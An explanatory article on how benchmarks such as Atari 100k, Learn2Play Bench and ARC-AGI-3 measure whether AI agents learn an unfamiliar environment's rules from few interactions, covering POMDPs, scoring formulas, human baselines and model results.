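# How benchmarks test whether AI agents learn world models from little experience

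## What an agent has to learn about an unfamiliar environment

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly acts on something outside itself, called its environment, and receives information after each action. The environment might be a video game, a website or a robot's workbench. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do, so it must find out by trying them. It usually can't try them freely, because games limit moves, and a robot takes time over each action and can break things. A group of benchmarks, most of them from 2025 and 2026, measures how well AI agents learn the workings of such an environment from only a few dozen or a few hundred tries.

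### The environment and its rules

The standard formal description of such an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, define it by five parts, ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state is everything about the environment at one moment that bears on what happens next.
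- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- O is the set of observations, meaning what the agent can receive back.
- T is the transition function. From the current state and the chosen action it gives the probability of each next state.
- Ω is the observation function. From the state and the action it gives the probability of each observation.

"Partially observable" means that an observation can leave some of the state hidden. Warrier and colleagues give the example of a cook with a covered pot, who judges from the steam and the elapsed time how much longer the food needs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A transition is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and stochastic if it can lead to different ones.

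Many versions add a reward, a number the agent tries to accumulate, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes both. Warrier and colleagues leave them out because they want to know what an agent learns about the environment, not how much reward it accumulates. With or without a reward, an agent that cannot see the state has to work with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in. The agent revises its belief after every observation. Its evidence is its history, the ordered record of its actions and observations.

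### Two switches and a lamp

For example, a toy environment might be a box with two switches, A and B, and a lamp. In each test, the agent chooses which switches to turn on and sees whether the lamp lights. Both switches then reset to off. One of four rules determines which switch settings light the lamp, and all four are equally likely before the first test.

| Rule | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
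|---|---|---|---|
| A alone lights the lamp (B does nothing) | lit | dark | lit |
| B alone lights the lamp (A does nothing) | dark | lit | lit |
| The lamp needs both switches | dark | dark | lit |
| Either switch suffices | lit | lit | lit |

When both switches are off, the lamp stays dark under every rule. The agent acts by setting the switches and observes the lamp, but it does not know the transition function. Equivalently, one can treat the rule as a hidden part of the state that never changes, so that learning the rule means inferring a hidden state.

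In a noisy variant, the lamp lights with some probability p when the switches satisfy the rule, independently in each test, and never lights when they don't.

The example is a simplified version of the "blicket detector", a machine that developmental psychologists have used since 2000 to study how people infer causes. It switches on when the right object or combination of objects is placed on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) ran a version with four objects and two kinds of rule: conjunctive, where the machine needs all the causal objects, and disjunctive, where any one of them is enough. They called the causal objects "nexioms" instead of blickets so that knowledge of the older experiments wouldn't affect the result. They also point out that a positive result can be ambiguous, as the last column of the table shows. If the machine switches on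 with A and B together, the cause could be A, B, or the pair.

### World models and policies

A world model is whatever an agent has learned that lets it predict how the environment will respond. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* acknowledges that the term has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it for an internal representation that helps a system interpret its present situation, and others use it for a model that predicts how that situation will develop. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, which is an approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound.

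Under that definition, a world model can be stored in the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that training sets, or it can be written down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, sort written models into free prose, structured records and executable code. A model in code, usually called a code world model, has the advantage that one can run it and compare its predictions with what happened. Whatever its form, a world model has to predict the effects of interventions. Someone who has only seen both switches go on together can predict the lamp from the switches, but doesn't know what happens when one stays off.

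A policy, unlike a world model, is a rule for choosing the next action given the history. A policy can work without a world model. For example, if the goal is to light the lamp, turning on both switches works on the first attempt under all four rules, so an agent that follows this policy never learns which rule holds. If switch B is then disconnected, that agent can't tell from its policy whether the lamp can still be lit, while an agent that knows the rule can answer immediately. Warrier and colleagues distrust reward as a measure of understanding because a high score may come from a memorised policy. They test agents with environment-level queries instead, which are questions whose answers depend on the whole environment rather than on one observed run of events.

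So when does competence imply a world model? Richens and colleagues proved that it does for agents that can reach many different goals requiring several steps. Their argument is a recipe for reading the transition function off an agent's choices. In the terms of the noisy lamp, offer the agent a bet on n tests in which the switches satisfy the rule. It can bet that the lamp will light at most k times, or that it will light more than k times, and its first action commits it to one side. Repeat the offer for different values of k. A competent agent changes sides somewhere, and where it changes gives away the probability that the lamp lights. In general, if P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate obtained this way, then

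|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error shrinks as n grows, even for an agent that fails often. Very rare transitions are an exception of sorts, because a small absolute error can still be a large one relative to P, and an agent may do well without having learned them.

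A second theorem in the same paper covers the contrasting case, in which every goal must be met immediately after the first action, as with lighting the lamp. In that case, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not randomise. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but the estimates are less accurate for agents that randomise. In practice, the method also does not require competence at every goal. Richens and colleagues tested it on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the recovered model was still accurate on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

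The theorem does not establish that an agent uses the model its policy contains, for planning or anything else. Failure does not show that a model is missing either, since an agent can know how an environment works and still plan badly. Success is weak evidence of a world model when an agent achieves a single goal, and strong evidence when it achieves many varied, multi-step goals.

### Two ways of learning

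Sample efficiency is how little interaction an agent needs to perform or predict at a given level. Action efficiency counts only the agent's actions in the environment, not its thinking or computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of games without instructions, measures action efficiency and compares agents with human players using a score called relative human action efficiency (RHAE).

Agents learn in two ways that differ greatly in sample efficiency. The older is reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the agent's weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns what to do in each state directly from experience. This is slow because each improvement of the policy requires fresh samples, and a large environment requires a great many (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Model-based reinforcement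 learning needs fewer samples because the agent also fits a model of the transitions and rewards and practises inside it. Even so, reinforcement learning can still take a lot of experience. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) gave each agent 10,000 episodes to learn to remember a single binary signal until the end of an episode. An agent limited to a hundred actions in total cannot learn this way from scratch.

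The newer approach keeps the model's weights fixed. A large language model has already been trained on an enormous body of text, and during a task it works from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. This context includes the history of actions and observations, and the model's behaviour can improve as that history grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this in-context improvement. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), the probability of action a_t given the current observation o_t and the context C_t, with the weights θ fixed. The agent learns only through changes in C_t. They add that the context must contain evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions, so responding to a prompt does not count by itself.

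A long interaction overflows the model's context, so the harness, the software around the model, has to decide what to keep. It also passes the model's chosen actions to the environment and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context; and controls that work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A harness can also change the form in which the agent accumulates knowledge. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system built for unfamiliar environments, the language model writes its account of the rules as a program, and the harness replays the recorded history to find where the program's predictions are wrong. The resulting world model is stored in a file, and the language model's weights don't change.

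A benchmark result for such an agent reflects both the model and its harness. "Little experience" refers only to experience of the test environment. The agent also draws on what the model learned in training, much as an adult learning a new game draws on other games they have played.

The context can also mislead the agent. If the environment's rules change during the interaction, which is called rule drift, earlier evidence reflects rules that no longer apply. Run and Ding treat this as the central difficulty of learning in context, because the outdated evidence remains in the context alongside the new evidence.

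### Exploration and uncertainty

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exploitation, taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, from exploration, giving up some immediate return for information. Active exploration means deliberately choosing actions for what they will reveal. In the lamp example, the two goals conflict. Turning on both switches is the best way to light the lamp, but it reveals nothing about the rule because the lamp lights whatever the rule is. Turning on only A may leave the lamp dark, but either outcome eliminates some of the rules. Expected information gain measures this difference as the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits.

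Trying actions at random is a poor way to explore an unfamiliar environment. Osband and colleagues built a grid of N rows in which an agent gets the large reward only by moving right at all N steps, and each step right carries a small penalty. An agent that acts at random finds the reward in a given episode with probability 2^−N, and an agent guided by the small penalties learns to avoid moving right.

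Exploration can remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, such as not knowing which of the four rules holds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness and remains however much data the agent collects. In the noisy variant, an agent that knows both the rule and p still cannot be sure whether the lamp will light next time. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the distinction depends on how the problem is described. If the lamp's failures came from a loose wire that the agent could learn to inspect, uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric would be epistemic.

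More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it carries information about the unknown quantity, a condition left out of the usual shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is the part more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from a region where outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the unknown quantity. No number of these examples reduces the uncertainty about that quantity, but one observation from elsewhere removes it entirely. Similarly, turning on both switches a thousand times in the noisy variant would give a good estimate of p but leave all four rules exactly as likely as before.

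Low experience, the choice of actions and randomness thus require different skills. With few observations, the agent has to infer all it can from them. It also has to choose informative tests, since it can reason faultlessly from tests that could never have settled the matter. When outcomes are random, it has to judge how far to trust a single one. This can conflict with using few tests, because repeating a test is often necessary with the noisy lamp, though it teaches the agent nothing new about the ordinary one. An agent that names the wrong rule may have failed at any of these, and the wrong answer doesn't show which. A single score can even get worse while the agent is learning. Grams and colleagues split the reward an agent misses into a part due to what it has not yet discovered and a part due to not using what it has. In their worked example, the total missed rises from 6 to 12 between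 two episodes, while the part due to missing knowledge falls from 6 to 3.

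## Measuring how fast an agent learns: budgets and learning curves

Benchmarks measure sample efficiency in two ways. Some give every agent the same budget of interactions and score what it can do at the end. Others let an agent attempt a task several times and measure how much it improves.

### A fixed budget: Atari 100k

The standard fixed-budget benchmark is Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020. An agent learns each of 26 Atari games from scratch, with 100,000 steps per game. The game repeats each action for four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames per game, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts at 1.85 hours of play.

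Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

For example, in *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called EASimulus that averaged 236.5 points on Breakout. A random player scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5, so the agent's normalised score is (236.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) ≈ 8.15, about eight times the human's margin over random play. On Alien, the same agent's normalised score is only 0.07.

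The random and human scores are fixed numbers that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, with the human scores coming from a professional player, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The player learned each game under the same sample limit as the agents, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026). So a score of 1 is roughly what an experienced video game player reaches after two hours with that game.

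A few very high scores can dominate the mean over 26 games. EASimulus has a mean of 1.818 but beats the human reference in only 12 games. Its mean is 0.21 higher than that of Simulus, the agent it extends, and about half of that gain comes from Breakout. Most papers therefore also report the median and the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all runs.

The early agents scored far below human level. SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues published with the benchmark, learned to predict the game's next frames and practised on those predictions. Its median score was 0.13. IRIS (2022) reached 0.29 by using a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the game as a sequence of discrete tokens. DreamerV3 (2023), which predicts a compressed internal state instead of the screen, reached 0.49.

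Simulus continues the line from IRIS. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *M3*, described it under its earlier name, M³. The agent repeats four steps: it plays, learns to encode what it sees as tokens, trains a world model to predict the next tokens and rewards, and then trains its controller entirely on episodes that the world model generates. It also has a form of curiosity. Four prediction heads learn from different parts of the data, and the agent measures how much their predictions P₁ to P₄ disagree:

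δ = H(average of the Pᵢ) − average of the H(Pᵢ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If all four heads predict the same odds for a coin flip, δ is zero, so δ measures epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. In generated episodes, the controller receives δ as a bonus on top of the predicted game reward, so it can learn to seek out poorly understood parts of the game without using real steps.

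EASimulus adds a second prediction task, which is to say where on the screen something will change. By 2026, though, the agents with the best scores in the following table had no world model to practise in:

| Agent | Practises in a world model | Mean | Median | IQM | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | 1.150 | 0.575 | 0.521 | Peng and colleagues |
| Simulus | yes | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 | Peng and colleagues |
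| EASimulus | yes | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 | Peng and colleagues |
| BBF (2023) | no | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | Chen and colleagues |
| Stabilised deep Q-learning | no | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | Chen and colleagues |

The last row is the agent from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It learns how much reward each action is worth, and most of its design is meant to keep those estimates from growing out of control when it reuses the same data many times. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") also learns action values, using a large network that it partly resets at intervals. A high score on Atari 100k is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a world model it could use for another goal in the same game.

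The table leaves out EfficientZero V2 (2024), a strong competitor that searches through possible futures before every move. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named it the record holder in 2025. Peng and colleagues exclude agents that search ahead, citing fairness.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, because the same agent's score can vary from paper to paper. DreamerV3's median is 0.575 in Peng and colleagues' table and 0.466 in Chen and colleagues'. Cohen and colleagues reported a human-level median for Simulus, but Peng and colleagues got 0.737 when they ran its official code.

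### What the budget leaves out

The budget counts only steps in the game, and its most obvious omission is computation. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists training times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the same two hours of play, one training run takes 7 hours with an agent called STORM and 168 hours with another called IRIS.

Extra computation can buy sample efficiency, but not automatically. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their value estimates. The IQM rose from 0.84 to 0.96, at about 8.1 times the processor hours. When they instead widened a single BBF network to a similar total size, training took 14 times as long as the original and the IQM fell to 0.72. (Their baseline is lower than the 1.045 in the table probably because they made two learning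 updates per game step, where BBF does best with eight.)

Steps used for tuning are harder to see. Lim and colleagues state that they tried two batch sizes and reported the better result for each game. The run behind each reported score used 100,000 steps, but choosing it required a second set of runs. Picking the better of two noisy results also raises the score a little, even if batch size makes no difference. Nobody counts the steps that researchers have used since 2020 to develop agents on these 26 games.

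The benchmark also trains and scores agents on identical game layouts, so Chen and colleagues note that an agent can do as well by memorising a route as by understanding the game. The games also suit the agents, since Feigenbaum and colleagues say they need no advanced exploration or memory, and Lim and colleagues add that they are all deterministic. Results are still uneven, and on Private Eye the best of the seven agents in Peng and colleagues' table scored 114 points, compared with a human reference of 69,571.

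A final score also doesn't show how quickly an agent reached it. Two agents can finish with the same score even though one got there in a tenth of the steps. The area under the learning curve would distinguish them, and the choice of measure can affect how agents compare. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which used a far larger budget of 200 million frames, an agent called Wayfarer compared better with DreamerV3 on area under the curve than on average score over the last tenth of training.

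### Improvement across attempts: Learn2Play Bench

A language-model agent with fixed weights can't use 100,000 steps, and it may already know the Atari games from its training text. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by giving agents five or ten attempts at each of 20 newly written text games. The rules are hidden and are either new or contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't.

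The agent receives a goal and a list of valid actions, reads a text response after each action, and gets a score at the end of the episode. Outcomes are deterministic. Ten of the games are fixed, so every episode repeats the same instance and remembering a map or a recipe is enough. The other ten are reshuffled. In Poisoner, for example, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes.

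Li and colleagues ran three independent trials of every game. A trial has ten episodes in the five hardest games and five in the rest, and the five hardest together carry half the weight in the final averages. They divide each raw score by a reference score for the game, usually the proved optimum, and multiply by 100. With T episodes, R trials, m_r the best score in trial r and y_t the average score in episode t, the four metrics for one game are:

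- Max = (1/R) Σ_r m_r, the average of each trial's best score.
- Mean = (1/T) Σ_t y_t, the average over all episodes.
- Learning Gain (LG) = (y_{T−k+1} + … + y_T)/k − (y_1 + … + y_k)/k, where k is T/2 rounded down, but never more than 3. This is the late average minus the early average.
- Learning Slope (LS) = β₁ in the line y_t = β₀ + β₁t that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

One trial of GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, produced raw scores of 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 against a reference score of 791. After normalisation, these give a Max of 10.5, a Mean of 9.5, a Learning Gain of 2.5 and a Learning Slope of 1.0. The agent made one large improvement, then stalled at about a tenth of the reference score.

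Learning Gain and Learning Slope are easy to misread. An agent that works out the rules during its first episode and then plays perfectly has a gain of zero, because everything it learned in that episode counts as starting ability. Both metrics are also based on the number of attempts, while the RHAE score of ARC-AGI-3 is based on the number of actions.

### The ranking depends on the metric

Li and colleagues ran eleven models in the same harness, an open-source coding agent called OpenCode. They also ran two of the models in their makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and had college students play the same games.

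| Player | Max | Mean | LG | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
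| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Among the eleven models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 leads on Max and Mean. Qwen 3.8 Max ranks fourth on Max but leads on both measures of improvement. Qwen's 2.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 in Learning Gain could easily be due to chance, because each model had only three trials and the standard deviation between trials was 4.5 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's 7.6-point lead over Qwen on Max is less likely to be due to chance.

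Changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. Opus 5 in Claude Code outscores every model in OpenCode, including its successor Opus 5.5, on all four metrics. Opus 5 also costs less in Claude Code, at $0.65 per episode compared with $2.57 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6-SOL gains 17 points on Max when it is switched to Codex.

The human row with a Max of 84.3 combines results from different people. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and for each game Li and colleagues took the student with the highest peak. The agents' Max averages three trials without picking the best, so the selection favours the humans on Max. On Mean, the same selected players score 53.5, below Opus 5.5 at 61.0. The average over all participants is below every model except GPT-5 Mini on Max, Mean and Learning Gain.

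The students also earned extra pay for the highest scores, which may have encouraged them to gamble on new strategies. Some stopped investigating. In Model Auditor, where the player probes a machine and then predicts its outputs, one of the two best players made 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 probes over the five episodes, and the other made 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0.

Li and colleagues think people explore more widely than agents. On the fixed games, they compared the top three players in each game with Opus 5 agents using six different memory methods. Consecutive action sequences were less similar for the humans (0.54) than for the agents (0.66). After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents 52 out of 238 (22%). The first comparison is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker because players chosen for a high peak score will tend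 to have set new bests, and because one of the six methods keeps no information from earlier episodes.

### Raw histories and summarised lessons

Those six methods differ in what the agent carries from one episode to the next. Li and colleagues tested each with Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, and the table shows averages over the three models.

| Method | What carries over | Max | Mean | LG | LS |
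|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | written lessons about rules and mistakes | 60.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| EvoTest | a rewritten prompt and a small program that reads the game state | 58.7 | 43.7 | 6.2 | 1.71 |
| Memory | complete records of earlier episodes | 57.6 | 44.5 | 11.4 | 3.04 |
| ReasoningBank | a growing bank of reusable lessons | 57.3 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 1.82 |
| Naive | nothing | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 | −0.10 |
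| Agent Workflow Memory | procedures taken from successful episodes only | 51.3 | 34.6 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The Naive row is a useful check on the metrics. An agent that forgets everything shouldn't improve, and it doesn't.

Surprisingly, plain records give the most improvement on average. With Kimi K3, they lead on three of the four metrics and tie with EvoTest for first on Mean. But with Opus 5 they lead on none of them, and EvoTest has the best Max, 66.1 against 60.9. Plain records are also expensive, because the whole history goes into the prompt for every action. With Opus 5, they cost $3.09 per episode, against $0.79 for Reflexion.

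Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn thin evidence into a firm rule, while a raw record lets the agent go back and reconsider. Their example is the stuck GemForge trial, in which Opus 5 with EvoTest had tried only one gem fusion, jade with opal, and it had failed. The rewritten prompt then ruled out all fusions at that level and the next, including combinations the agent had not tested. They add that this case does not prove that summarising causes the difference in scores. A raw record also doesn't help an agent that never rereads it. In another of their cases, Opus 5 in OpenCode still had its earlier episodes available in the session, but it too drew a blanket rule from a failed fusion and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of the 791 points.

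OpenCode itself lets the model decide when to look back at earlier feedback or run a calculation. With Kimi K3 and Opus 5, it scores higher on Max than all six methods. With GPT-5 Mini, it scores 34.0, while the worst of the six scores 47.0, so this freedom seems to help only a model that can use it.

### When the details change but the rules do not

The reshuffled games make it harder to improve by memorising actions. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built a control version of each reshuffled game that repeats a single instance, and compared learning slopes over ten episodes.

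Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope of the seven models tested when the instance stayed the same (the control), at 4.90 points per episode, but its slope was only 2.23 when the instance changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 4.49 to 2.34. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51 and from 4.19 to 3.31. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 3.16 to 3.57 on the nine games available for it. An agent that masters a repeated instance quickly has little room left to improve, which flattens its slope in the control, so Qwen's rise probably doesn't mean that change helps it learn.

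In the game records, the agents seem to differ in how well they use past experience. In SynergyCorp, the player has to please a series of bosses within 30 actions, and the objects on a boss's desk indicate what that boss likes. Opus 5 had learned this connection by the tenth episode of one trial. It used the objects to infer what unfamiliar bosses liked and scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used an action to test each new boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out every boss's preferences by trial and error and scored 67. In Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position.

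Improvement on reshuffled games is better evidence of a world model than improvement on fixed ones. However, an agent can learn a game's rules and still score poorly because it plans badly. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms under hidden taboos. Opus 5 correctly wrote down the taboos that mattered, but it filled the rooms one guest at a time and had no safe room left for the last arrival.

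## ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against human players

ARC-AGI-3 counts every action an agent takes from its first contact with a game, and compares the total with the number people needed when they first saw the same game. Learn2Play Bench scores whole attempts, so an agent that wastes half of its first attempt on pointless moves can still look like a fast learner. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark's two predecessors were sets of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to produce its own evidence by acting.

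### How the games work

The benchmark has 135 games, each played on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Time advances only when the player acts. After each action, the agent receives the new grid, or a short sequence of grids if the action sets off an animation. A game offers some or all of seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The agent knows which controls it has but not what they do. Apart from directions on how to reply, its only instructions are "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", so it has to work out what winning means.

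ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes some of the games. In ls20, the player moves through a map with a symbol that must go through several transformations to match another object. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of several objects until they reach given heights.

Every game has at least six levels, and the public ones have between six and ten. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough to win sometimes by luck. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier with new mechanics, so an agent that passes a level without understanding it will probably struggle later. The designers also tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. Players do need to know that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, what symmetry is, and that some objects pursue goals. But the games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and they don't use green to mean "go".

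Random play was a problem in the 2025 preview, and ARC Prize conceded that brute force could beat some of the games. StochasticGoose, the winning entry in the preview's competition, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the image on the screen. It took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

For the full benchmark, ARC Prize ran a random player for up to a million steps and required that it beat no level beyond the tutorial. ARC Prize also mapped the states reachable in a level and estimated how often random play would win, allowing at most one win in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels can be easier. For example, a random player wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. These checks rule out luck, but an agent could still win through a long search without much understanding, so the scoring has to account for that.

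ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which the models' makers could in principle see because the games pass through their servers. It keeps another 55 fully private for its prize competition. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for the semi-private games.

### From action counts to a score

The score is relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For a level that people complete in h actions and the agent in a actions,

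level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. On completed levels, the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies that the ratio of human to agent actions is squared first, then capped at 1.15. An agent therefore reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, is inconsistent about the cap. Its text gives a maximum of 115%, which matches the methodology, but its printed formula applies 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of about 1.32.

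The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

game score = min( weights of completed levels / all weights, Σ (weight × level score) / all weights )

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels with very efficient play on the others. The total score is the plain average over all games.

Take a game with five levels, in which the agent completes four:

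| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. This is below the limit for four completed levels, 10/15 or 66.7%, so the limit doesn't change the score. Of the 63 percentage points the agent misses, 33 come from the unfinished level and 30 from using twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 4.

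An agent can score 100% while falling slightly short of people on a level, although ARC Prize describes that score as matching people on every level. If the agent in this example reached the cap on the first four levels, it could take 59 actions on the last one, nine more than the human baseline, and still score 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes longer than that would earn less than 4% of its credit. That is true for the level itself, but an agent stopped on level 2 also never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

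### The human baseline

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in person in San Francisco. Participants had 90 minutes, one attempt at each game and no instructions. ARC Prize paid them about $130 plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

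Humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 in this sense, but participants finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

The low completion rate probably understates what people can do, because many players gave up early. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, though staff prompted players to stop only after 20. Players earned $5 for each game they finished, so moving on from a hard game was often sensible.

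The baseline h leaves these failures out, since ARC Prize computes it only from players who completed the level. ARC Prize first used the second-best of these players, then switched on 14 April 2026 to the median, or the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. It made the change because an unlucky guess could dominate a score when one of the fastest players set the baseline. In at least one level, the player had to make an early choice without enough information to choose well, and a wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. ARC Prize also raised the level cap from 1.00 to 1.15 at the same time, because players who easily beat the baseline on almost every level were still losing points for a single weak one.

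The change makes no difference on levels that only two people completed, such as the last level of bp35, because the second-best of the two is also the slower. On these levels, one person's result represents the "typical" human.

ARC Prize estimated that the two changes shifted scores by about half a percentage point overall. That barely affects a person's score, but it is as much as the best model scored at launch, so launch scores differ noticeably between versions of the technical report. The version of 20 April 2026, which uses the new scoring, gives 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. In the public games, completing only the first level at human speed earns between 1.8% and 4.8% of the game's score, so these models were failing or using far more actions than a person almost from the start.

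### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when ARC Prize analyzed 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and interpreted the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had interpreted them as pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, and The Decoder reported that it had solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

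ARC Prize tested the next model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published both results in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every model, and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. Faisal (2026) reported the scores of later models in *ARC Prize 2026*.
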